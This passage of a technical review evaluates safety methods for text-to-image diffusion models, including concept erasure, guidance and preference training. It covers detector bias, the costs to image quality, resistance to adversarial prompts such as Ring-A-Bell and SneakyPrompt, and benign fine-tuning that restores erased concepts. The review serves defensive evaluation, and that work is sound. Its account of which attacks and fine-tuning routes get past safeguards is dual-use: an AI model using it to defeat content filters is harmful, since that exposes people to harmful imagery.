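False alarms make percentage reductions look too small, because they count as harm that the method failed to remove. Suppose the detectors flag 6% of harmless images and catch every harmful one. AlignGuard's fall from 36% to 11%, a 69% reduction, would then mean that truly harmful images fell from about 32% to 5%, an 83% reduction.

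The choice of detector can determine whether a method appears to help or harm. In *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization*, Peng and colleagues generated ten images for each prompt and kept the safest. Q16 flagged 80% of UCE's images, nearly twice the rate for the untreated model. When an image counted as inappropriate only if at least two of the four vision-language models agreed, UCE's rate was slightly lower than the untreated model's. UCE's images matched their prompts poorly, with a CLIPScore of 20.63 against 27.26 for the untreated model, so Q16 may have reacted to damaged images.

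Comparisons are most reliable when one team runs every method with the same prompts and detectors, though the team usually knows its own method best. AlignGuard's result on I2P holds up well in this respect, because Ruan and colleagues had a competing method to promote and still measured a figure only two percentage points higher than Liu and colleagues did.

### Erasure and guidance on newer models

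UCE and RECE edit separate cross-attention layers, which newer diffusion transformers lack. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted ESD and UCE to one of these models, FLUX.1-dev, and compared them with a new guidance method, AHV-D&S.

FLUX has 1,368 attention heads, small units that determine which words influence which parts of the image. The new method works as follows:

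1. For each word in the prompt, measure how strongly every head responds to it, which gives a list of 1,368 numbers.
2. Compare this list with stored lists for risky concepts, such as blood, and for 100 harmless objects.
3. If the word's list is closer to a risky concept, reduce the word's influence on the image, and apply a lower threshold in the heads most sensitive to that concept.

This is possible because a few heads account for most of the response. In a test with everyday objects, the 5% of heads that responded most strongly accounted for 78% of the total.

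The table shows how much flagged content remained after treatment, as a share of what the untreated model produced. The sexual column uses NudeNet's detections in images generated from 100 explicit prompts. The other columns use a separate detector and 1,000 prompts in total.

| Method | Sexual | Blood | Horror | Weapons | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 94.6% | 92.2% | 95.4% | 102.5% | 85.6% |
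| UCE | 66.7% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 90.7% |
| AHV-D&S | 45.9% | 33.4% | 52.3% | 35.2% | 22.7% |

ESD removed very little harmful content on FLUX, although it had worked well on Stable Diffusion. This may be partly because the researchers adapted it by training only the key matrices in the shared attention layers, unlike ESD-u. The new method did better in every category but still left a lot of harmful content. Three people rated the sexual content from 1 to 5, and their average rating fell only from 3.70 to 2.39. Generating an image took 8.2 seconds instead of 5.8.

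The experiment shows that good results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are weak evidence about newer models. It didn't include any model with safety preference training, so it leaves open whether AlignGuard's advantage would carry over to FLUX.

### Combining methods

Since the methods fail on different prompts, a developer can use more than one. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCO*, tested a method that rewrites the prompt and can run on top of any other defense. It acts only when a detector flags an image:

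1. A language model proposes ways to extend the prompt, one token at a time, up to 12 tokens.
2. The generator makes a rough image for each candidate, using only four denoising steps.
3. CLIP compares each rough image with small samples from 25 safe and 25 unsafe images made by the same system and labelled by people.
4. The method keeps the candidates whose images are closest to the safe examples and furthest from the unsafe ones, then generates a full image from the best prompt.

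The researchers tried it on 181 sexual prompts written by GPT-4 and on 200 captions of real pornographic or otherwise unsafe images. The table gives the share of prompts for which NudeNet flagged the image, before and after adding DiSCO to systems built on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Existing defense | GPT-4 prompts, before | After | Captions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.4% | 63.0% | 45.8% |
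| SLD (maximum) | 34.3% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| RECE | 13.3% | 1.8% | 10.5% | 2.7% |
| ESD | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

DiSCO removed a larger share of the flagged images from SLD and RECE than from the undefended model. The researchers attribute this to the two defenses complementing each other. Chance may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. If a defended system only occasionally produces an unsafe image for a given prompt, a second attempt will often be safe whatever the new prompt contains.

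The test also favors DiSCO in another way, because DiSCO uses NudeNet to select which images to replace and the test uses NudeNet to measure the result. An image that passes the first time is not replaced, so it cannot fail later. A separate experiment added random text to 340 adversarial prompts whose images NudeNet had flagged. This alone cut the flagged share from 100% to 73.2%, while DiSCO cut it to 63.1%. Generating a new image with random text added to the prompt therefore accounted for more than 70% of the improvement.

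The search also takes a lot of compute. It makes 180 rough images for each flagged prompt, which takes about as many denoising steps as 14 ordinary images at 50 steps each. A company could use the search for the few prompts that get past its other defenses, but can't build it into published weights.

Combining safety methods doesn't always add much protection. As described earlier, adding a safer text encoder to strong guidance brought almost no improvement. But Schramowski and colleagues found that guidance worked even better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had removed sexual images from the training data. Liu and colleagues recommend combining AlignGuard with a prompt filter on hosted services, but they don't report testing the two together. A useful experiment would run AlignGuard on the same prompts with and without mild guidance, and check whether guidance fixes the images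 AlignGuard still gets wrong.

### What developers disclose about their own models

Most of the developer practices these papers describe are filters. Liu and colleagues describe commercial services that block words, use a language model to check or rewrite prompts, and analyze finished images. Their sources include documentation for Midjourney and DALL-E 3 from 2022 and 2023, so current practice may differ. They name no commercial service that uses ESD, UCE or safety preference training.

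For open-weight models, the documented measure is filtering the training data, as with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its successor, 2.1. The benefit of filtering was also narrow. *Disciplined Diffusion* reports 47.5% fewer nudity detections for version 2.1 than for 1.4 on I2P's sexual prompts, but across all I2P categories, Liu and colleagues measured almost the same IP for version 2.1 as for 1.5 (0.35 against 0.36).

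Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who deploys SLD to state which content it suppresses, because the same technique could be used to censor a model. For a model with published weights, the deployer would also need to state whether the protection is in the weights or in a separate filter.

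## Measuring the cost to image quality and prompt following

Safety training can also make a model worse at harmless images. Most papers measure this damage with FID, which compares generated images with real photographs, and CLIPScore, which compares each image with its prompt. Liu and colleagues computed both for AlignGuard on 3,000 harmless COCO captions:

| Model | FID before | FID after | CLIPScore before | CLIPScore after |
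|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 69.77 | 70.96 | 33.52 | 32.32 |
| SD 2.1 | 70.45 | 71.99 | 34.99 | 34.13 |
| SDXL | 68.90 | 75.20 | 35.60 | 34.67 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID got worse by 1.7% and CLIPScore fell by 3.6%. On Stable Diffusion XL, FID got worse by 9%. The variety of the images hardly changed, as the average LPIPS distance between pairs of outputs stayed at 0.71 on version 1.5 and fell from 0.62 to 0.59 on XL.

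These figures rule out a collapse like the one Liu and colleagues found when they used UCE to erase 723 concepts, which lowered CLIPScore to 3.06. The damage to image quality and prompt following could still be serious, because FID and CLIPScore can both miss it.

### What FID and CLIPScore miss

FID summarizes each set of images by the mean and covariance of its features. If these are $\mu$ and $A$ for the generated images and $\nu$ and $B$ for the real ones, then

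$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu - \nu \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}(A) + \text{Tr}(B) - 2\,\text{Tr}\left(\left(A^{1/2} B A^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

This formula does not include the prompt. If a model swapped the images for two prompts, drawing a convincing dog for "a cat" and a convincing cat for "a dog", its FID would stay the same.

FID also depends on the number of images. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) found that the measured value for $N$ images is roughly

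$$\text{FID}_N \approx \text{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

where $K$ differs from model to model. As an invented example, model A has a true FID of 20 and a $K$ of 50,000, while model B has a true FID of 21 and a $K$ of 45,000. With 3,000 images, A scores 36.7 and B scores 36.0, so the worse model appears better. With 30,000 images, A scores 21.7 and B scores 22.5. The 2019 paper shows such a reversal between two networks with the same architecture.

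The bias can be large in small samples. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), FID rose by 25% when the researchers cut the sample from 600 images to 60. Kernel inception distance (KID), an alternative metric, did not change on the same images. Safety papers use larger samples, but their FIDs still differ widely. For untreated Stable Diffusion 1.4, Yousaf and colleagues measured 17.23 with 10,000 images, while *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports 37.35 on about 3,000 captions.

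AlignGuard's FID change of 1.19 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is therefore hard to interpret. The measured decline also depends on small choices. When Liu and colleagues merged the safety experts with 50 prompts instead of 100, FID worsened by 0.71 instead of 1.19, and CLIPScore by 0.18 instead of 1.20.

FID can improve while CLIPScore worsens. When Liu and colleagues reduced the LoRA's rank from 4 to 2, FID was 68.68, better than the untreated model's, but CLIPScore was 32.87, worse than the untreated model's. CLIPScore fell as the rank increased, reaching 30.99 at rank 16.

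CLIPScore gives one score for how well an image matches its whole prompt, and papers usually report the average over thousands of images. A fall of 1.2 in this average could mean that every image fits its prompt slightly less well, or that a few kinds of prompt now fail badly.

### Re-testing AlignGuard with preference scores

Ruan and colleagues tested AlignGuard again while evaluating their own method, T2I-SPO. They used harmless prompts from three collections and scored the images with models that predict people's preferences. One of these, ImageReward, gave the following averages for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

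| Method | Pick-a-Pic | HPD | DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.130 | −0.014 |
| RECE | 0.071 | 0.104 | −0.127 |
| AlignGuard | −0.106 | −0.080 | −0.168 |
| T2I-SPO | 0.282 | 0.233 | 0.032 |

AlignGuard lowered scores by 0.15 to 0.27 on each collection. If these scores behave like rewards in the Bradley-Terry model, a drop of 0.27 means that people would prefer the untreated model's image about 57% of the time, which is a noticeable but not severe decline.

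The other scores suggest that AlignGuard's images are still attractive but follow their prompts less well. On all three collections, an aesthetic predictor scored them slightly higher than the untreated model's images (5.47 against 5.43 on Pick-a-Pic, for example), but CLIPScore fell by 0.8 to 1.8.

T2I-SPO had two advantages in this test. Its quality labels came from PickScore, a model of the same general kind as ImageReward, and 2,495 of its training pairs came from Pick-a-Pic, one of the test collections. Its lead over the untreated model was largest on Pick-a-Pic, at 0.121, but it also led by 0.103 on HPD and 0.046 on DrawBench, so overlap with the test collection can't explain the whole gain. Its average PickScore was 0.1 below the untreated model's on every collection, so the method didn't simply learn to raise its PickScore.

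Safety training may still have reduced image quality or prompt following, despite the higher ImageReward. T2I-SPO also trains for quality, and many of its training images come from the stronger Stable Diffusion XL, so a gain from the quality training may hide a loss from the safety training. To separate the two effects, the researchers could train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the quality pairs alone and compare that model with T2I-SPO.

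### Separating the intended cost from the damage

Suppose a user asks for "a man stabs another man in a kitchen with blue tiles", and the safety-trained model draws two men cooking there. The image matches the prompt less well because the stabbing is missing, which is the intended effect of safety training. It would be unintended damage if the tiles were white or one of the men were missing, or if the model now drew only one man when a user asked for "two men cooking".

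A score computed on harmful prompts can mix up the two. Ruan and colleagues' UAScore, which combines safety and quality in one number, has this problem. It is

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(Q - 19.31) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-2.62 - C)$$

where $Q$ is the average PickScore, $C$ is the average safety cost, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The two constants are averages for an untreated model. Ruan and colleagues computed both halves on harmful prompts, where PickScore partly rewards an image for showing the harm that the prompt describes.

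The published averages for the full I2P set give these values for the two sigmoids:

| Model | Flagged images | Quality term | Safety term | UAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated SD 1.5 | 35.5% | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.696 |
| AlignGuard | 13.2% | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.690 |
| T2I-SPO | 17.1% | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.784 |

The untreated model scores slightly higher than AlignGuard, although detectors flag nearly three times as many of its images. AlignGuard and T2I-SPO are both close to the maximum on the safety term, so almost 90% of T2I-SPO's lead over AlignGuard comes from PickScore.

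The UAScore's cost model and PickScore also chose the preferred images in T2I-SPO's training pairs. The UAScore therefore measures how well T2I-SPO learned its own training objective, which other methods did not train for. Ruan and colleagues nevertheless present it as a fair measure for all methods because its cost model doesn't depend on the method tested. Reporting safety on harmful prompts and quality on harmless prompts separately would be more informative.

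### Asking questions about each image

Yousaf and colleagues looked for unintended damage with TIFA, a test that checks whether an image shows the details in its prompt. It works in three steps:

1. The model generates one image for each of 4,081 harmless prompts.
2. A vision-language model answers prepared questions about each image, 25,829 in total. For "a small blue book sitting on a large red book", they might ask which book is larger and what color it is.
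3. The score is the percentage of answers that agree with the prompt.

The original test used an older model, BLIP-2, to answer the questions. Yousaf and colleagues replaced it with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, along with the share of I2P's sexual prompts that still produced detectable nudity.

| Method | Nudity | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA | TIFA, food |
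|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 84.1 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 83.5 |
| RECE | 6.0% | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 80.2 |
| SLD (medium) | 20.8% | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 82.3 |
| DES | 1.2% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1% | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 68.7 |
| MACE | 6.3% | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 54.9 |
| Safe-CLIP | 24.0% | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 58.1 |

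DES, which retrains the text encoder, is the paper's main example. Its FID improved, but its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points, or 6.2%. The score fell by 13.0 points on questions about food but by only 1.2 on questions about spatial relations. The test has so many questions that chance is unlikely to explain the overall drop. The loss was greater on long prompts. GPT-4o scored the untreated model at 56.1 and DES at 44.5 on 100 prompts averaging 66 words, a drop of about a fifth.

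Yousaf and colleagues conclude that FID and CLIPScore create an illusion of high utility. The case against FID is strong. For example, AdvUnlearn has a better FID than SLD, although its TIFA score is more than 10 points lower. CLIPScore does better than they suggest, since it ranks the methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and SLD. The mistake is to treat a one-point fall in CLIPScore as negligible, when it accompanied a loss of 2.4 TIFA points for SLD and 4.7 for DES.

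CLIPScore also fails to show which categories of prompt the damage affects. For DES, it stayed near 0.30 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in every category, including food.

The Safe-CLIP row needs caution because Poppi and colleagues measured a much smaller change in Safe-CLIP's FID, from 14.7 to 15.7. The two teams probably tested different versions or settings.

### How retraining the text encoder loses details

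To explain DES's losses, Yousaf and colleagues examined the embeddings that the text encoder gives to harmless prompts. They measured how spread out the embeddings are. If $z_i$ is the embedding of prompt $i$, scaled to length 1, and $\bar z$ is the average over $B$ prompts, the spread is

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert z_i - \bar z\rVert^2 = 1 - \lVert \bar z\rVert^2$$

If all the embeddings pointed in the same direction, the spread would be zero and the denoiser could not distinguish the prompts. The ratio of the trained encoder's spread to the original's, $R = S_\theta / S_0$, was 0.80 for DES and about 0.72 for AdvUnlearn.

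They also checked whether each prompt kept the same neighbors. Let $N_i^0$ be the set of prompts closest to prompt $i$ in the original encoder and $N_i^\theta$ the set closest to it after training. Their overlap is

$$J_i = \frac{|N_i^0 \cap N_i^\theta|}{|N_i^0 \cup N_i^\theta|}$$

If a prompt keeps four of its five nearest neighbors after training, the old and new sets contain six different prompts in total, so the overlap is $4/6 \approx 0.67$. If it keeps three, the overlap is $3/7 \approx 0.43$. DES's average was 0.52, which is between these two values. In the original encoder, "three golden retrievers" should be close to "three dogs" and far from "a cat", but after training, "a cat" may be among its neighbors.

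Yousaf and colleagues use the term "semantic collapse" for the combination of lower spread and changed neighbors. DES's TIFA score fell more in categories where the spread had shrunk more (a correlation of −0.86 between the spread ratio and the loss) and in those that kept fewer of their original neighbors (−0.90). Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68.

These correlations come from about a dozen categories and a single method, so they can't establish the cause. Overlap also doesn't explain why AdvUnlearn did so much worse than DES, since its average overlap was almost the same, at 0.50.

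#### Preserving the structure with SAGE

A stronger test is to prevent the collapse and see whether the details return. Yousaf and colleagues did this with SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization), which adds two terms to DES's loss. DES is already designed to keep each harmless prompt's embedding near the original, but small shifts in different directions can still change which prompts are close to each other.

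One of SAGE's terms penalizes any loss of spread:

$$L_{\text{spread}} = \max(0,\; S_0 - S_\theta)$$

The other preserves the similarities between neighboring prompts. For each prompt, it takes the 15 nearest neighbors in the original encoder and compares their cosine similarities before and after training. Yousaf and colleagues standardize both sets of similarities, which makes the term equal to

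$$L_{\text{local}} = 1 - \text{corr}\big(s_\theta(i,j),\, s_0(i,j)\big)$$

where $s(i,j)$ is the similarity between prompts $i$ and $j$. Restoring the old similarities could also restore unsafe associations. To guard against this, SAGE adds the original embedding of "nudity" to each new embedding before making the comparison.

Both terms helped:

| Training | TIFA | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
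| None | 76.3 | 17.23 | 26.5 |
| DES | 71.6 | 16.23 | 25.5 |
| DES with the spread term | 74.5 | 15.74 | 26.2 |
| DES with the local term | 76.0 | 15.99 | 26.2 |
| SAGE (both terms) | 75.4 | 15.93 | 26.4 |

SAGE recovered about 80% of what DES had lost on TIFA, and its nudity rate on I2P was the same as DES's. It also raised the spread ratio to 0.96 and the neighbor overlap to 0.63. These results support the view that the distorted embeddings caused much of the damage. The local term alone preserved details even better, but it gave slightly less protection against adversarial prompts.

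The loss in prompt following may be larger when safety training covers more than sexual content. When Yousaf and colleagues trained SAGE on violence and illegal activity as well as sexual content, its CLIPScore was 24.9, compared with 26.5 for the untreated model. That drop is larger than the one for DES in the nudity experiment. Yousaf and colleagues report no TIFA score for the broader version.

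#### Whether the explanation applies to the denoiser

Yousaf and colleagues found that AlignGuard also loses details. It leaves the text encoder unchanged, so distorted embeddings can't explain the loss. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, its TIFA score fell from 79.1 to 75.9. Its score fell most on questions about activities, from 72.3 to 66.9, and rose slightly on counting. SAGE fell to 75.7 on the same model, so its advantage on version 1.4 did not carry over. Its food score dropped by 6.5 points.

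Yousaf and colleagues say that SAGE doesn't apply directly to methods that leave the text embeddings unchanged. Nobody has tested whether a similar collapse happens inside a denoiser during preference training. Fu and colleagues' safeguard for preferred images might prevent such damage, but they did not test it on safety data.

### When safety training appears to improve a model

*SafeDiffusion-R1* reports that its safety training improved prompt following. The evidence is GenEval, which uses an automatic judge to check 2,212 images from 553 short prompts. The overall score is the average of six tasks:

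| Task | Untreated SD 1.4 | Nudity and GenEval-style prompts | Nudity prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97.8% | 99.1% | 96.9% |
| Two objects | 39.7% | 61.4% | 43.9% |
| Counting | 31.6% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Colors | 74.7% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Position | 3.0% | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| Colors of two objects | 5.8% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| Overall | 42.08% | 47.83% | 44.12% |

The main model improved partly because it was trained on GenEval-style prompts, and nearly two-thirds of the gain came from prompts with two objects. Its counting score fell by about five images out of 320, which could easily be chance.

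The version trained on nudity prompts alone gives better evidence of how safety training affects these skills. Its 2-point gain suggests that the training did not damage them. The gain may come from the reward, which uses a model of human preferences and so could favor better images as well as safer ones.

FID, by contrast, worsened from 37.35 to 52.28 for the main model, while CLIPScore barely changed (0.313 to 0.311). The researchers attribute the higher FID to training on generated images, which differ from the COCO photographs used as the standard. That is plausible, since images can become more polished and less like everyday photographs without becoming worse. But real damage to image quality could also raise FID, and the paper supports its explanation only with selected examples. Ratings from people who didn't know which model made each image would help settle the question.

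Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) warn in *GenEval 2* that a fixed automatic judge, such as GenEval's, can become less reliable as image generators improve. This matters less for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is older than GenEval, than for current models.

### A minimum test set for harmless prompts

COCO captions describe everyday scenes, so they rarely include subjects similar to the harms that safety training targets. Training is more likely to damage images of those related subjects. According to *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), erasing "horse" can degrade images of donkeys and zebras, and the damage grows with the strength of the erasure and with how closely the concepts are linked. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing "red car" also affected "red bus", and that the usual metrics missed such effects.

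A developer could cover the main risks with five groups of tests, running the original and trained models on the same prompts with the same starting noise:

1. Generate at least 10,000 images from ordinary captions and compute FID, KID and CLIPScore. The number of images must be the same for both models.
2. Run TIFA or a similar question-answering test, and report every category along with the average. Add about 100 long prompts, where DES lost the most. If the training data included prompts in the style of a benchmark, use a different benchmark.
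3. Test harmless subjects that resemble the harmful ones, such as swimwear, surgery, chefs with knives and spilled ketchup. *OVERT* (2025) offers 4,600 harmless prompts that look harmful, in nine categories. It was designed to count refusals, but a model with safety training in its weights usually changes the image instead of refusing. The developer should therefore check whether each image still shows what the prompt requested.
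4. Use safe rewrites of harmful prompts that were not in the training data, such as "two men cook in a kitchen with blue tiles". A model that has learned to avoid kitchens or pairs of men will fail here.
5. Show people pairs of images, one from each model in random order, and ask which follows the prompt better and which looks better. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that only 20 of 37 papers used human ratings at all, many of them with fewer than 100 samples per model.

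Developers should decide whether their policy allows nude art before they see the test results, because otherwise they can reclassify any damage as intended. Ruan and colleagues use the example of Giorgione's *Sleeping Venus*, a Renaissance painting of a nude goddess. A clothed Venus counts as damage if the policy allows such paintings, but as an intended change if the policy forbids all nudity.

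## Testing safety against adversarial prompts and later fine-tuning

Users of a published model can write adversarial prompts, worded to get past its safety training, and can also change its weights. Tests with ordinary prompts don't measure how well the safety training withstands either. If a company runs the model as a service, users can't change the weights, but the company may weaken the safety training when it fine-tunes the model for a customer.

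### How preference-trained models respond to adversarial prompts

Liu and colleagues tested AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four attack methods, all of which started from the CoProV2 test prompts. The table gives IP for each attack, with the unaltered prompts for comparison:

| Prompts | Untreated model | ESD-u | AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoProV2, unaltered | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| MMA | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
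| P4D | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

AlignGuard had the lowest IP on every set. On average, it reduced IP by 83% on the adversarial prompts, compared with 86% on the unaltered ones.

However, most of these attacks were weak. The untreated model produced fewer flagged images from the MMA and P4D prompts than from the unaltered ones. The attacks are designed to make prompts look innocent, which may have removed some of the harmful request. Only Ring-A-Bell clearly got past ESD-u, whose IP nearly doubled. AlignGuard did worse on Unsafe Diffusion, a set of ordinary prompts written mostly by people, where its IP was 0.16.

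The starting prompts also favor AlignGuard because they resemble its training data. The main text doesn't specify whether the attacks were tuned against the untreated model or against AlignGuard. Prompts tuned against the untreated model may miss AlignGuard's weaknesses, so a stricter test would tune them against the model being tested.

Ruan and colleagues used two of the same attacks to test T2I-SPO, with very different results:

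| Method | Measured by | SneakyPrompt | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Liu and colleagues | 21% | 22% |
| ESD-u | Ruan and colleagues | 9.0% | 33.8% |
| UCE | Ruan and colleagues | 12.0% | 36.8% |
| AlignGuard | Liu and colleagues | 9% | 8% |
| T2I-SPO | Ruan and colleagues | 5.5% | 30.2% |

Both papers tested ESD-u, and its results help explain the difference. Ruan and colleagues' figure for ESD-u is higher than in the other paper for MMA but lower for SneakyPrompt. A stricter detector alone would have raised both figures, so the two teams probably used different prompts. Ruan and colleagues don't say which prompts their attacks started from, but they may have used ones published by the attacks' developers, as Park and colleagues did when they tested DUO against nudity with 200 SneakyPrompt prompts. The choice of detector could also contribute, since detectors disagree widely on adversarial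 prompts.

The figures therefore can't show that AlignGuard resists MMA better than T2I-SPO. Comparing each method with ESD-u in the same paper is fairer. On MMA, AlignGuard's IP was about a third of ESD-u's, while T2I-SPO's was only 11% lower. That favors AlignGuard, but AlignGuard also had the advantage of familiar starting prompts. *SafetyBPO*'s average IP of 0.09 on four adversarial sets matches AlignGuard's average, but is just as hard to compare.

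### Whether unlearning images works better than unlearning prompts

DUO's developers argue that safety training should remove harmful visual features, because a model that only learns to avoid particular prompts can still produce harmful images when a prompt is reworded. Park and colleagues measured the defense success rate, the share of images in which a detector found no unsafe content. For nudity, it was nearly 90% against Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt and Concept Inversion, a test in which the attacker has the model's weights. This is a good result, but at that rate roughly one attempt in ten still succeeds, and a user can try many times. NAVER Cloud, which helped develop DUO, therefore goes too far in its plain-language account, *Putting a stop to dangerous imagination* (2025), when it concludes that the model cannot generate harmful content however a prompt is phrased.

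Park and colleagues describe the protection against violence as less complete, but they plot the rates without stating them in the text. They asked GPT-4o whether each image might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or cause anxiety. This question covers more than violence, so some images counted as failures may have been gloomy rather than violent.

Stronger protection usually costs image quality. Park and colleagues tested values of $\beta$ from 100 to 2,000, and plotted the defense rate against how closely harmless images matched the original model's. For nudity, the curve bends sharply. Beyond that point, lowering $\beta$ adds little protection but quickly damages other images. They recommend 500 against adversarial prompts and 250 against an attacker with the weights. The table gives quality scores on harmless captions for these settings and for the two they used in their violence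 examples:

| Harm removed | $\beta$ | Attack | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated model) | – | – | 13.52 | 30.95 |
| Nudity | 500 | Adversarial prompts | 13.65 | 19.88 |
| Nudity | 250 | Attacker has the weights | 13.59 | 30.84 |
| Violence | 1,000 | Attacker has the weights | 13.37 | 30.78 |
| Violence | 500 | Adversarial prompts | 18.28 | 30.18 |

The CLIPScore of 19.88 is probably a misprint, since the stronger setting below it scored 30.84. The protection against nudity therefore worsened performance very little on these measures. For violence, the setting used against adversarial prompts had a worse FID than all three erasure methods compared, including ESD, which scored 16.87.

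When the attacker had the weights, DUO's model often produced completely corrupted images instead of safe ones. The detector counts these as successful defenses, and they are useless to the attacker. Park and colleagues found it hard to block this attack without corrupting the image. They suggest that to resist such an attacker, a model has to lose the harmful features entirely, not just steer around them.

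These results support training on images, but they don't show why it works. AlignGuard also learns from images and resists reworded prompts well, even though its loss pairs each unsafe image with its prompt. A direct test would be to train DUO twice on the same pairs, with and without the cross-attention layers, and compare the two models on adversarial prompts.

The attack with the weights also leaves those weights unchanged. It can't show what happens when someone trains the model further.

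### How harmless fine-tuning brings content back

People routinely fine-tune published models to draw a pet, imitate a style or handle a new subject. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) showed that this fine-tuning can restore erased concepts even when the new images seem unrelated to them. The paper found this effect, which it called concept resurgence, in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1.

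Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, compared 11 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They fine-tuned each erased model on about 5,000 harmless captioned images from COCO in three ways: by adding a LoRA, by training only the cross-attention layers, and by training the whole denoiser. They then gave the models harmful prompts and checked the images with LlavaGuard and NudeNet. These are the robustness scores for six of the methods, where higher means that more of the safety survived:

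| Method | LoRA | Cross-attention only | Whole denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| UCE | 0.819 | 0.786 | 0.942 |
| SalUn | 1.000 | 0.869 | 0.726 |
| ESD | 0.950 | 0.657 | 0.684 |
| STEREO | 0.923 | 0.549 | 0.383 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.087 | 0.120 | 0.159 |

The order of the methods is more informative than the size of the scores. The published formula is

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

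where $\Delta$ is the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning. A model that didn't change would score 0.5, and a score of 0.98 would mean that fine-tuning had made the model safer. Alam and colleagues instead treat high scores as a sign that little changed.

Training a model to resist adversarial prompts doesn't reliably protect it from later fine-tuning, so the two threats need separate tests. AdvUnlearn was trained specifically against adversarial prompts, yet it came last or second to last among the 11 methods in all three tests. STEREO, also built to resist adversarial prompts, held up after a LoRA was added but did poorly after full fine-tuning. RECE, which also erases alternative vectors for a concept, did well throughout, so the two kinds of protection can go together.

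Fine-tuning can also make adversarial prompts more dangerous. After full fine-tuning, ESD scored 0.684 on the main set of harmful prompts but only 0.020 on Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts. RECE fell much less, from 0.980 to 0.727. The caption language also mattered, with nine of the 11 methods scoring lower after fine-tuning on Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi captions than on English ones.

Standard quality checks would not have revealed any of this. FID improved for all 11 models after fine-tuning, and CLIPScore rose or stayed the same. A company relying on these scores could conclude that the update had worked and release a less safe model.

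Even a handful of photographs can be enough. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased the concept "gun" and then taught each model to draw a particular dog from four pictures. They used three common personalization methods. The table shows how often the models still produced a gun:

| Erasure method | Before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
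| ESD | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| UCE | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Co-Erasing | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| ResAlign | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| SHACE | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Most of the figures are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 tests per figure, so a gap of 0.02 may come from a single image. ESD's rise from 0.02 to 0.24 is too large to come from one image.

The LoRA looks almost harmless for ESD in this table, but it made ESD much less safe on UDA, a set of adversarial prompts, where its rate rose from 0.20 to 0.60. On P4D, another adversarial set, the rate fell from 0.47 to 0.28, so fine-tuning doesn't weaken a model on every test.

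Both studies tested only concept erasure, not AlignGuard, DUO, T2I-SPO or any other model trained on safety preferences. Their results suggest a risk for those models but don't measure it.

### Defenses meant to survive fine-tuning

ResAlign and SHACE, the last two methods in the table, are meant to make erasure durable. ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning during the erasure itself, using several fine-tuning setups. This kept guns rare on ordinary prompts, but the rate of gun images on UDA rose from 0.36 to 0.56 after DreamBooth fine-tuning.

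Li and colleagues' method, SHACE, controls where the erasure is stored. They found that some attention heads barely change during ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned erased models, the outputs of these stable heads ended up closer to the original model's than the outputs of other heads did. Later fine-tuning may therefore undo erasure that alters the stable heads.

To find these heads, Li and colleagues fine-tune the original model on unrelated subjects and compare each head's output before and after. If the columns of $U_0$ and $U$ are the $r$ main directions of the output before and after, their similarity is

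$$\text{Sim} = \frac{\lVert U_0^{\top} U\rVert_F^2}{r}$$

This is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if they are completely perpendicular. The ranking also accounts for how much the strength of the output changes. SHACE then freezes the 30 most stable heads and erases the concept by training the rest of the model with a loss much like ESD's.

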